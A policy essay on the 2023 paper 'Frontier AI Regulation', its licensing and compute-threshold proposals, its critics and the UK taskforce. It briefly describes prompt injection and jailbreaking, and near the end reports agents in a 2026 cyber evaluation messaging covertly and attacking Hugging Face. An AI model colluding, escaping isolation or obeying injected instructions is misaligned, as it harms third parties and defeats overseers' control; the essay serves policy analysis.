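The deployment safety problem is that a developer may know about a danger and still be unable to prevent it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals, which is called jailbreaking. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. For example, an email assistant might open a message that looks harmless to the user but contains an instruction to send the user's private data to the attacker.

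Better training would not remove the difficulty entirely, because the same output can be useful or harmful depending on who asked for it. Persuasive text can serve a company's staff newsletter or a propagandist's false story, and an artist may alter someone's photograph with permission while a harasser does so without it. The developer usually can't tell these uses apart, so a filter strict enough to stop the propagandist will also hinder the company.

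This matters for regulation before release because a company might otherwise respond to a bad test result by adding a filter. According to the paper, someone has to check how reliable the filter is, and sometimes the model should not be released.

### How fast models spread

The most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but running a finished model costs far less. Many more people can therefore afford to misuse a dangerous model than to build one. The authors collected five cases of a model or its abilities spreading:

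| Original model | What followed | Time taken | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (Nvidia), which generates faces | Anyone could copy the model; people found fake social media accounts with its pictures later that year | Immediate for the model itself | Nvidia released it openly in February 2019 |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind), which predicts protein structures | OpenFold, of similar ability | About 2 years | Other researchers rebuilt it and released their version |
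| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Gopher (DeepMind) | About 7 months | Another company developed a stronger model |
| LLaMA (Meta) | Copies of LLaMA | About 1 week | Users leaked it |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Alpaca (Stanford) | About 3 months | Researchers trained LLaMA on another OpenAI model's answers for under $600 |

They said that these cases were not necessarily typical and that some were harmless or beneficial. The cases also have different policy implications. A rule on open release would have covered StyleGAN, and a security requirement might have prevented the LLaMA leak. Neither would have stopped DeepMind from building Gopher, but DeepMind is the kind of company a regulator could find and inspect anyway. Alpaca is weaker evidence than its low price suggests, because later research found that its training method doesn't reproduce the larger model's abilities, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote.

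LLaMA is the strongest case because it spread against Meta's terms. Once people have copies of a model, its developer can't withdraw it or add a safeguard they can't remove.

This problem makes the other two more serious. If a model runs only on the developer's computers and a user discovers a dangerous ability, the developer can restrict the model or switch it off. Some harm may already have happened, but the developer can limit further harm. After a leak or an open release, the developer no longer has that option, so a regulator who wants to prevent the harm has to act earlier. The risk of theft means acting earlier still, because a thief can take a model before its developer releases it.

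The authors generally considered open release an important public good that lowers costs and helps academics hold companies to account. For frontier models, however, they thought it might be prudent to wait until the developer could show that release was safe, which for some models might mean waiting indefinitely. They compared this to the way security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the company has had time to fix it.

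### Standards and information

The authors wrote mainly with the United States in mind and proposed three building blocks: a process for setting standards, information for regulators, and ways to make companies comply.

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed that safety standards grow out of companies' practice and later become law, as GovAI's survey paper had described, with academics and civil society groups taking part. Governments could speed this up by paying for research, giving academics computing power, demanding safety evidence when they buy AI systems, and helping to develop a market in independent auditing. In 2023 nobody had a reliable set of tests for dangerous capabilities, so a law that only required companies to "test for danger" would have specified little.

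The authors described several methods a government could combine to get information about AI development. It could ask companies to disclose facts about their models and how they develop them, or make reporting compulsory, as American law has done for companies' finances since 1934. Officials or outside auditors could inspect the companies, and the law could protect employees who report dangers.

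Spies would have good reason to hack a regulator that holds details of every frontier model. The authors therefore advised the regulator to ask only for information it clearly needs, delete it on a schedule and let few people see it.

The authors thought governments could start on both of these building blocks immediately, and that doing so would also help with the AI systems already in use. They were much more cautious about enforcement.

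### From self-certification to licences

In the mildest form of enforcement, companies voluntarily agree on standards, and an industry body or outside certifier checks whether they meet them. The authors considered this a useful start, since later law often builds on such schemes, but probably not enough for frontier models or for the strongest models of 2023.

The next step is a supervisory authority with legal powers. It could demand documents, visit sites, order audits and require companies to report serious accidents. A company that broke the rules could be publicly named, fined or excluded from the market. Many of these ideas came from financial regulation. The American securities regulator, for example, can bar a person from serving as a director of a listed company. The authors reserved the most severe penalties for extreme conduct, such as repeatedly releasing models that help cybercriminals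 do billions of dollars of damage while ignoring explicit orders to stop.

An authority of this kind mostly punishes a breach after it has happened. A licence works in advance, because the company may not act until it has permission. The authors distinguished two kinds:

- A deployment licence would allow a company to release a model widely once it had shown that it met the safety standards. Drug approval works in much the same way.
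- A development licence would come earlier. To get one, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run.

Development licences are less common in other industries, and the authors gave more reasons for them. A model could be stolen before release. Companies also let employees and paid testers use models before public launch, and they may never launch some models, keeping them to produce inventions or other research. A rule that applied only at launch would miss these cases.

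"Frontier AI Regulation" cited two American precedents for requiring permission to train a model. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it and has to fly it under restrictions. Most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government, follow rules on handling them and accept inspections. The authors saw a likeness to AI in that the research itself can hurt people. The comparison with germs is inexact, because officials know that anthrax is dangerous before a laboratory orders it, whereas a developer applying to train a model wouldn't know what the model will be able to do.

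The authors argued that licensing would be justified only for the riskiest activities, with evidence of a sufficient chance of large-scale harm, and only if other kinds of regulation appeared inadequate. Requiring licences for the AI systems of 2023 could impose a burden out of proportion to their risks. The requirements should not shut out new companies, and governments might subsidise smaller ones to help them comply. More generally, the authors warned that rushed regulation could lock in bad rules. They wanted investment in standards and testing methods first, and a regulator with enough expertise to challenge the companies.

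These conditions are hard to reconcile with the case for acting early, which is that dangerous abilities may appear without warning. Licensing is the tool best suited to acting early, but it has to wait for evidence of danger. If that evidence came from a model that already had the dangerous ability, the licence would be too late for that model. The authors didn't say how much evidence would be enough, or whether a forecast could count. Both a supporter and an opponent of licensing could have signed the passage, and it may be worded that way partly because the authors worked for so many different employers.

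### What developers would have to do

"Frontier AI Regulation" described safety standards as the main substance of any regime and proposed four to begin with, all of which would also suit ordinary foundation models.

The developer would assess the risks by testing what the model can do and how controllable it is. The developer would test for dangerous capabilities during training as well as immediately afterwards, since training can take months and someone could steal a half-finished copy. Controllability tests would check whether the model invents facts, refuses harmful requests and can deceive its testers. The authors expected these tests to be harder to design than those for dangerous capabilities.

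A capability would count as dangerous only if the risk were significantly higher with the model than without it. If a library book already explains how to make a weapon, a model that repeats the book adds little. The rule is sensible for a single model but less safe for a series of them, because each new model could add slightly to what is freely available without adding enough to count.

Outside experts would also examine the model. They would need skill at getting unusual behaviour out of models, enough time and money, and access similar to that of users. "Frontier AI Regulation" warned that a shallow audit could do harm by giving people a false sense of security. The results would go to a regulator or to the public, with sensitive details removed.

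The assessment would then determine how the company could release the model. The authors gave an example scheme with four levels:

| Assessed risk | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer simple school questions about biology | No extra limits under frontier rules |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Close monitoring, and limits on who receives the model itself |
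| Severe risk from some uses | An assistant that can help to develop vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning and bans on some uses |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reduce enough | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of a COVID-scale pandemic and order its manufacture | No release, protection from theft and possible deletion |

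A model at the uncertain level could move to "no severe risk" after perhaps 12 months of monitoring, if no clear evidence of severe danger had emerged. A year of careful testing by skilled outsiders would be reassuring, but if few people had tried to misuse the model, the lack of incidents would be very weak evidence of safety.

"Frontier AI Regulation" suggests that after release, the developer repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment about every three months and before any large update. The developer should also be able to withdraw a model quickly, which in practice rules out open release until the model appears sufficiently safe.

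"Frontier AI Regulation" supports several of these standards by citing the high levels of agreement in GovAI's survey from that spring. Schuett led the survey and co-wrote the paper, so the figures are not independent support.

The authors expected stricter standards later that would apply only to frontier models. Under these standards, companies would use the best available methods of alignment, security and internal auditing, and would forecast a model's abilities before a large training run, as Shevlane and colleagues had proposed.

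They would also avoid large jumps in capability. A standard could define a large jump as exceeding a set multiple of the computing power used for the largest model already known to be safe. If that model took 2 × 10^25 operations and the permitted multiple were three, the next model could use up to 6 × 10^25. If better algorithms had meanwhile doubled what a developer gets from each operation, the limit would fall to 3 × 10^25.

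The rule on jumps would restrict the leading companies more directly than anything else on these lists, because it would limit how fast they could advance even if they passed every test. It was also among the least popular ideas in GovAI's survey. The paper gives it one bullet point and does not suggest a multiple.

### A definition that works before training

If a law applies to development, a company has to know before it starts training whether the law covers its model. The definition used throughout the paper does not meet this requirement, because it depends on what the finished model might be able to do. Appendix A considers other definitions for use in legislation and concludes that none is fully satisfactory.

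One option is to let an expert regulator keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it as it learns. But the list could grow until it burdened harmless work, and a company would still have to guess whether its next model would have a listed capability. Another option is to define foundation models by the breadth of their training data. A large collection of web pages is clearly broad and a set of weather records is clearly narrow, but many collections fall in between.

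The third option is training compute. The law could treat any foundation model that takes more than, for example, 10^26 operations to train as potentially dangerous. Because large training runs are so expensive, companies plan their computing carefully and would know beforehand whether the law covered them. The authors estimated that 10^26 operations would cost around $100 million or more, so a company able to reach the threshold could probably also afford to comply. They expected models trained with more compute to have broader and deeper abilities, and to be more likely to have dangerous ones.

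They also described the defects. One is that a fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. They suggested lowering it by a formula tied to new models' scores on standard tests, much as some American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. If the formula halved the threshold each year, it would be 2.5 × 10^25 after two years. That would catch more of the efficient models, but it would also start to cover developers with less money, so the threshold would be less closely linked to the ability to pay.

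A second developer could also continue training a model that the first had released. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and releases it openly, and someone else trains it further with 5 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, although neither developer exceeded it alone. As a possible remedy, the authors suggested minimal requirements for openly releasing models that used a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount.

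"Frontier AI Regulation" considers regulating only those new models likely to be more capable than the strongest model already shown to be safe. This threshold would adapt quickly, but it is difficult to tell in advance which of two models will be more capable, because one may use more computing power while the other has better data or a new algorithm. A regulator would need confidential technical details to judge, and might still get it wrong.

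The authors ended this discussion without a definite recommendation, but they were firmer about another use of the same number. A law could exempt every model below 10^26 operations from the outset, so that universities and small companies would know it did not apply to them. Used this way, the threshold would protect small developers, and crossing it would not by itself prove that a model is dangerous.

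### What the authors doubted

Some of the authors preferred to define frontier AI by a developer's aim of pushing general capabilities beyond what exists. A regulator might identify such projects by their use of more training compute than any model already deployed. It could then decide whether the rules applied without first judging a model's dangers. But such a rule would cover the most advanced project even if it posed no serious risk, which weakens the connection with public safety.

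"Frontier AI Regulation" also acknowledged that the scheme depends heavily on training being expensive. If millions of people could one day build a dangerous model, supervising a handful of companies would achieve little. Governments would have to put more effort into regulating use and protecting society against attacks. One protection it gave as an example was having companies that make DNA to order screen the sequences customers request.

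"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledges uncertainty about how dangerous the next models would be, when those dangers would appear, whether anyone could identify the risks in advance, and whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. It also notes that companies might move to countries with looser rules. To address this, it suggests applying the rules to models offered to people in a country, wherever the developer is based, since companies would not want to lose those customers.

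Other worries were that complying with the regulation would cost money and could slow useful work, including safety research. The authors "tentatively" believed that their approach could still support innovation, because it would target few developers and address dangers before smaller companies built products on the models.

Licensing could give more power to the few companies that held licences. To prevent this, the authors wanted competition authorities to be able to act against abuses of market dominance, and governments to support wide access to low-risk models. They proposed less to prevent abuse by governments. A state that can forbid the development of a model could use that power for narrow political ends, and a corrupt or authoritarian one almost certainly would. The authors asked where to place the regulator, what checks it would need and how little power it could work with, but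 did not answer these questions.

On regulatory capture, *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledged that the companies a regulator would supervise have much of the expertise it needs. The proposed remedies included waiting periods before officials could take industry jobs, staff rotation, independent advice, and detailed input from academics and civil society before any of the proposals took effect. These measures concern a regulator that already exists and don't address influence over its original design, which is what a paper with eight authors from AI companies would affect.

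Despite these doubts, Anderljung and colleagues argued that governments should act immediately, even while uncertain about the best approach, because setting up a regulator takes years and AI develops quickly. In their summary, they said they were confident that frontier AI needed regulation. They were still asking whether negligence and liability law could meet some of that need, which American agency should be responsible, and whether licensing was "both warranted and feasible right now".

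## July 2023 onwards: the critics and the replies

Four days after *Frontier AI Regulation* came out, Jeremy Howard published a critique of it, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Howard is a founding researcher at fast.ai, an institute that tries to make AI techniques more accessible. He had set out to attack the proposal the way security testers attack software, and Markus Anderljung and Jade Leung agreed to this and gave him drafts before the paper was public. Yonadav Shavit, who also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, helped him strengthen his criticism.

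Other critics had started earlier, in response to the pause letter in March or Sam Altman's request for licences in May. The critics often disagreed with one another. Howard opposed regulating the training of models, while others thought the companies training them already had far too much power.

### Licences and the companies that asked for them

Licensing can keep dangerous products off the market, but it can also protect licence holders from competition. A company that already has plenty of lawyers, testers and security staff loses little when the law requires them, while a start-up may never be able to hire them. The companies that called for licensing in May 2023 were among the most likely to get licences, and eight people from AI companies or their research labs then helped to write the July paper.

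Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this argument a month before the paper appeared, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They thought one could see the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, and that if the lobbying succeeded, companies would find it even easier to dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. They also worried about dependence on a few models. An attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in thousands of applications, and if every employer screens applicants with the same model, they may all reject the same person.

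Anderljung and Korinek accepted part of this criticism in January 2024. They said that heavier burdens on the most advanced developers might concentrate the market, and repeated the July paper's remedies of subsidies and antitrust action. But they expected a frontier model to cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing alone, so their rules would affect only a handful of rich companies. A firm without that much money can't compete at the frontier anyway. This argument gets weaker as training gets cheaper, because a newcomer might then be able to afford the computing but still need a licence.

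For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They did not approach employees of companies that develop general-purpose models. They counted industry influence as regulatory capture only if it led to a policy against the public interest, so lobbying alone did not qualify.

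Most interviewees worried that regulation would be weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those three doubted that it mattered much at the time. One said that talk of barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to training runs costing a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

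Some of what Wei and colleagues heard raises concerns about the July paper's proposal. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, and one think-tank executive gave the companies' voluntary commitments as an example. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. Anderljung and colleagues had proposed that standards grow out of company practice and later become law. A good practice is worth requiring even if a company invented it, but that process would give companies a head start in shaping the law. Lawmakers who lack expertise also tend to ask those who have it, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out, and in AI the dominant companies supply much of that expertise.

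The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the companies had faced many concrete bills. That summer, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most expensive models. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made some of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill in September.

A year later, according to *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), every American frontier company opposed strong regulation to some degree. All except Anthropic supported a federal law that would override state laws, even without adequate federal rules to replace them. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

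The companies seem to have preferred national rules to state ones, and mild rules to strict ones. If they had mainly wanted licensing to protect them from competitors, they would have behaved differently. OpenAI's request in 2026 may have been sincere, but a company facing different laws in different states also has a commercial reason to want a single law.

News coverage suggests the same. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Abeba Birhane, Riccardo Angius and colleagues found 249 signs of capture in 100 news articles. The most common justification, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. None of the 11 recurring arguments they found was a call for strict rules. Their definition of capture is broad, though, and includes breaking existing laws. The two people who labelled each article initially chose identical labels for only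 21 of the 100. Birhane and colleagues also said their study does not measure how much capture occurs.

Groups other than AI companies might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, but it still opposes a central regulator, which doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could all press to protect them from AI. The July paper's safeguards against capture deal mainly with AI companies, so they would do less to prevent capture by these other groups.

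### Who gets the full model

Howard thought that making models safe would put too much power in a few hands. He argued that a foundation model is a general-purpose tool like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that people will use it only for good. The only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model from the public and offer a restricted service, such as a chatbot. But people inside the company still have the full model. They can retrain it, study its workings and use it to build a better one. If AI becomes extremely powerful, they will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the government that is supposed to regulate them.

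He then argued that some people without access would train their own models, which cost perhaps $100 million at the time, an amount that hundreds of companies and most governments could afford. Others would steal a model by hacking, bribery or blackmail, or seek a job that gave them access to one. Governments would have to monitor personal computers to stop people from pooling them to train a model. He expected companies, states and criminals to end up with the full models while ordinary people used "safe" versions.

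Howard thought the proposed rules would be unnecessary if AI proved a fairly ordinary technology, and might lead to some regulatory capture, which society could live with, but that they would be dangerous if AI became the most powerful technology in history. He preferred rules on high-risk uses, disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and better protection for that infrastructure. He also wanted open models, so that many more people could look for threats and defend against them.

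His argument depends on models leaking enough to arm criminals but not enough to help the public. If companies protect their models well, criminals don't get them, and if the models leak to everyone, power isn't concentrated. A limited leak is possible, since a thief may prefer to keep a valuable model secret, but it is only one of several outcomes.

Anderljung and Korinek repeated the July paper's caution about open frontier models, and added that researchers had removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. They also suggested that if a model can find unknown flaws in software, people should use it to fix those flaws before hackers get access to the model. This would give defenders some of the help Howard wanted without an open release, although the company would still decide who counted as a defender. The approach works better for software than for disease,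 because a company can send out a software fix much faster than scientists can develop a vaccine and get it to everyone.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, written for GovAI and published in September 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues concluded that some future models would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. They looked for other ways to achieve what people want from open release. For example, a company can give outside researchers deeper access than ordinary customers get. This helps them find flaws, but the company remains in control, and control was Howard's main concern.

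GovAI also invited critics to discuss the July paper at a public webinar that summer, *How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?* Anderljung and Cullen O'Keefe summarised the paper, and Howard and Irene Solaiman commented on it. Solaiman was policy director at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models. Earlier that year she had published a paper describing release as a gradient with several steps between fully closed and fully open. The July paper's four risk levels fit this view better than a simple choice between open and closed. The authors kept their central proposal when they revised the paper in November.

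Both sides worried about irreversible mistakes. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it. Howard replied that a bad rule can also last for decades if somebody profits from it. Anderljung and colleagues have the stronger argument here, because a legislature can at least repeal a law, unless Howard is right that the law would make its beneficiaries too powerful to challenge.

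AI has become more centralised since then, largely because of the cost of building it. *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts AI with the computers of the 1970s, which became smaller and more widely distributed. The strongest AI models have needed ever larger data centres, because better performance has come from using more computing, data and power. The essay also describes increasing restrictions on closed models and an American lag in open ones. Howard was right to worry about concentration, but licensing was not needed to produce it.

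### Whether future catastrophe crowds out present harm

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to the pause letter in March 2023 with a statement on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They argued that AI was already doing harm through the choices of the companies that built and sold it. They said that companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, that synthetic media was spreading, and that a few people were gaining power. They wrote that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and working conditions.

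Two months later, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control it. The AI Now Institute likewise complained in *Artificial Power* about a focus on "hypothetical worlds" and wanted people to ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power was good for society. In a 2024 article, Gina Helfrich called for people to stop using the word "frontier", which she associated with colonial conquest. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) noted her criticism in a footnote in *From Principles to Rules* but kept the word.

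These critics could accept that catastrophe was possible and still object, because congressional committees have limited time for hearings and agencies have limited staff. If officials spend a year working out how to test models for help with biological weapons, they may have no time left for a welfare office that wrongly cuts off people's benefits. Rules limited to the most capable models could also miss harmful systems that are less capable. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argued that licensing is insufficient by itself, especially if it covers only the most capable models.

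Anderljung and Korinek said that governments should deal with both kinds of harm, and their article calls for further efforts to reduce bias and protect workers. But finding staff to work on both is harder than saying that both matter, so whether their reply answers the critics depends on what governments do.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about benefits. The researchers compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

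People remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, even after reading the catastrophic headlines. The headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It is good evidence against one version of the claim, that frightening stories make the public care less about present harm. But the critics were also worried about time and money. Legislators have limited time for hearings, even if the public can worry about two things at once. Hoes and Gilardi did not study legislators' schedules, agencies' budgets or the effect of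 years of news coverage. To test the critics' stronger claim, someone would have to compare how officials spent their time before and after frontier AI reached the agenda.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that talk of extinction had failed to produce lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them worked for advocacy groups with a practical interest in finding messages that work. *Brainrot* (2026) describes policymakers' choice of which AI risks to prioritise as a triage problem, and warns that companies have great influence over the ranking. It suggests focusing more on addiction and the loss of skills, which also received little attention in the 2023 agenda.

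### Whether a government could run the scheme

Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that anyone could enforce a licensing requirement. A criminal can ignore it, so the government would have to watch data centres, and more of them as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million about eight and a half years later.

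Their example was Falcon, one of the best open language models of mid-2023, which took 384 chips and 60 days to train. They put the cost at under $1 million, using the low end of rental prices. At the highest price they quoted, it would have been about $2.3 million, which many organisations could still afford. They thought that a licence limited to the largest models might be more practical but would help for a few years at most.

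A delay of a few years could still be valuable if governments used it to fix software or arrange screening of DNA orders, but it would be worth much less if officials treated the licence as a permanent solution. The July paper acknowledged that its scheme depends on training being expensive, so the disagreement is partly about how to use the delay.

Even if companies complied, officials would have to decide what to approve. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues examined four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They warned of "regulatory mismatch", where a rule does not address the harm that led people to ask for it. For example, licensing large models would do little to stop a bank from discriminating with a small one. They also found conflicts between goals. Testing a system for racial bias may require data on people's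 race, which a privacy rule might discourage a company from collecting.

Stanford HAI's policy brief on this work, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that a single AI "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict existing agencies. It also warns that officials would have to make value judgements to turn a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a test, and that some such tests may not be technically possible. The brief is more favourable to independent audits under government oversight and to reports of harmful incidents, because both would let officials learn about AI without a much larger staff. The July paper had also proposed both. The criticism therefore applies more to licensing, and to the new federal regulator that Anderljung and Korinek wanted, than to the 2023 agenda as a whole.

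Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, looked more closely at the comparison with medicines. Under what they call approval regulation, a company must run a minimum set of experiments, and the government's permission depends at least partly on the results. They gave several reasons why this might suit frontier AI poorly. The product is hard to define, because a developer may keep changing a model and its customers may attach other tools. It is also hard to estimate the probability of harms that nobody has seen. And the risks may spread from one person to another, whereas a drug mainly endangers the patient who takes it. A regulator would learn little from a trial of a chatbot's users about the risk to people whom one of those users might attack.

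American law adds further difficulties. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines how developers could challenge model licensing in court. The First Amendment may partly protect models or their outputs as speech, though not enough to rule out regulation. The government would also have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because taking that interest away requires a fair procedure. The paper treats these as problems that careful drafting could address.

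Schuett and colleagues at GovAI responded to some of the practical objections by recommending that governments begin mainly with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and add more specific rules as knowledge improves. Regulators would closely watch how companies applied the principles, since a company could otherwise interpret "safe" however it liked. The researchers based this recommendation on several assumptions, including that companies are best placed to invent safety practices and that their incentives differ from the public's.

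Combining those two assumptions is risky because the regulator would rely on companies' ideas while distrusting their motives. Schuett and colleagues also assumed that the regulator would start with limited expertise, but argued that judging a company's practices is easier than designing detailed rules. That is often true, but the regulator still has to know enough to notice what the company left out. Schuett and colleagues called for governments to build this expertise urgently.

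For the riskiest systems, Anderljung and Korinek suggested a "safety case", in which the company has to show that the risk is acceptable and the regulator probes its evidence. Officials could stop a model's release without having to prove that it was dangerous. But the problem Carpenter and Ezell raised would remain, because the company and the regulator may not know how to estimate a risk that has no precedent.

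### The four dangerous capabilities in 2026

In 2023, the most basic objection was that the dangers were speculative. Howard wrote that "we have time" and cited an estimate that the chance of transformative AI by 2043 was below 1%. Anderljung and Korinek cited a survey in which the median AI researcher saw an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In the same survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. Neither forecast settles the argument for regulation, because a model can be dangerous long before it does everything better than people. Anderljung and Korinek also said that governments should reduce the regulatory burden if AI turned out to be less risky than expected.

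The July paper gave four examples of dangerous capabilities, and by October 2026 the evidence was strongest for cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra*, published that September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its risk framework. According to Axios, OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. Although a company may gain publicity by calling its product powerful, it gives up sales by withholding part of it.

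The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is mixed. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The July paper's example was instead a non-expert who designs and makes a new weapon. The one randomised laboratory trial on whether AI helps novices with such work appeared in 2026 and found no significant benefit on its main measure. Because the trial used models from mid-2025, it is evidence against strong claims about those models but provides little evidence about later ones.

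There is now more evidence that AI can persuade people. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results don't show that anyone has used AI to change an election with tailored disinformation, which would also require reaching voters and competing with other messages.

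The fourth example was escape from human control through deception. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be acting mainly to find out how the test would score them. This was a serious failure of control, but it is not evidence that they were trying to escape human control permanently.

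The attack also counts against Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The agents attacked another company while OpenAI was testing them. Howard could answer that a test is a kind of use, but a law that covered only finished products would not have applied. But OpenAI's restrictions on Astra look much like the division he predicted, with full access for a few and a limited version for everyone else.

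Anderljung and colleagues had advised regulators to assume that the next generation of models might be dangerous. OpenAI took more than three years to place a model at its Critical level, so critics had some reason to doubt that the danger was imminent. Anderljung and colleagues had required evidence of a chance of large-scale harm before licensing, as well as signs that milder rules would not be enough. The cyber evidence goes a long way towards meeting the first condition. Whether the second is met depends on how well milder rules work in practice.

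## 2023 to 2026: the Oxford group in the British government

In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper on AI that planned no rules for frontier models. Ministers wanted to regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself", and thought it "premature" to take specific action on foundation models. Each existing regulator would apply five principles in its own sector: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles had no legal force at first, as Seger (2024) explained in *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024*. Ministers planned to make regulators take account of them once Parliament had time to legislate, but even then no developer would have had to test a model or tell the government about it.

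By the end of November, the government had hired its own AI researchers, persuaded nine companies to let governments test their next models, and turned a temporary taskforce into a permanent institute, but it had not changed the law.

### The taskforce changes its purpose

The government announced an AI Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding in April 2023, according to Computer Weekly. Its stated aims included "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption" of safe and reliable models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a plan to invest in public procurement and infrastructure, which is closer to industrial policy than to safety testing. All three gave GovAI as their affiliation, and Anderljung was a lead author of the July paper, so they know the subject well but have a stake in how it is described.

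In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak, discussed existential risk with him and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. A House of Lords committee had already proposed in 2018 that London host a summit by the end of 2019, though on the ethical use of AI. Sunak announced his summit in June 2023 and shifted the taskforce's focus towards safety.

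He chose Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, to lead it. Hogarth had signed the pause letter in March and had written that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". The government modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. In its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), it promised Hogarth the authority to make decisions quickly. He reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

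When Hogarth arrived, the science department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April. Eleven weeks later, in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), Hogarth claimed that its team had over 50 years of combined experience. By the end of October he put the figure at 150. Total years of experience are a good measure of how fast a team is hiring, but a poor measure of the quality of its work.

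Hogarth published that first report on 7 September, the day the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ritchie and colleagues connect the name with the debate on "frontier AI regulation" that followed the July paper. The timing fits, but OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had also used "frontier" in the name of their new industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, so ministers may have taken the word from them.

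### Who shaped and staffed it

The table covers the taskforce, the summit and the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that followed, up to spring 2024. "None stated" means the government's three progress reports mention no post at FHI or GovAI. It does not rule out an earlier connection.

| Tie to FHI or GovAI | Who | Part in the British work | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Jade Leung | Joined the taskforce in October 2023 | OpenAI; earlier helped to found GovAI |
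| Yes | GovAI secondees | Extra staff for the science department | GovAI |
| Yes | Ben Clifford | Worked with the government on the summit and AISI | GovAI research scholar |
| Yes | Former GovAI fellows | Full-time jobs at AISI | GovAI's three-month fellowship |
| None stated | Ian Hogarth | Chair from June 2023 | Technology entrepreneur |
| None stated | Matt Clifford | Sunak's joint representative for the summit; vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board | Co-founder of the investor Entrepreneur First |
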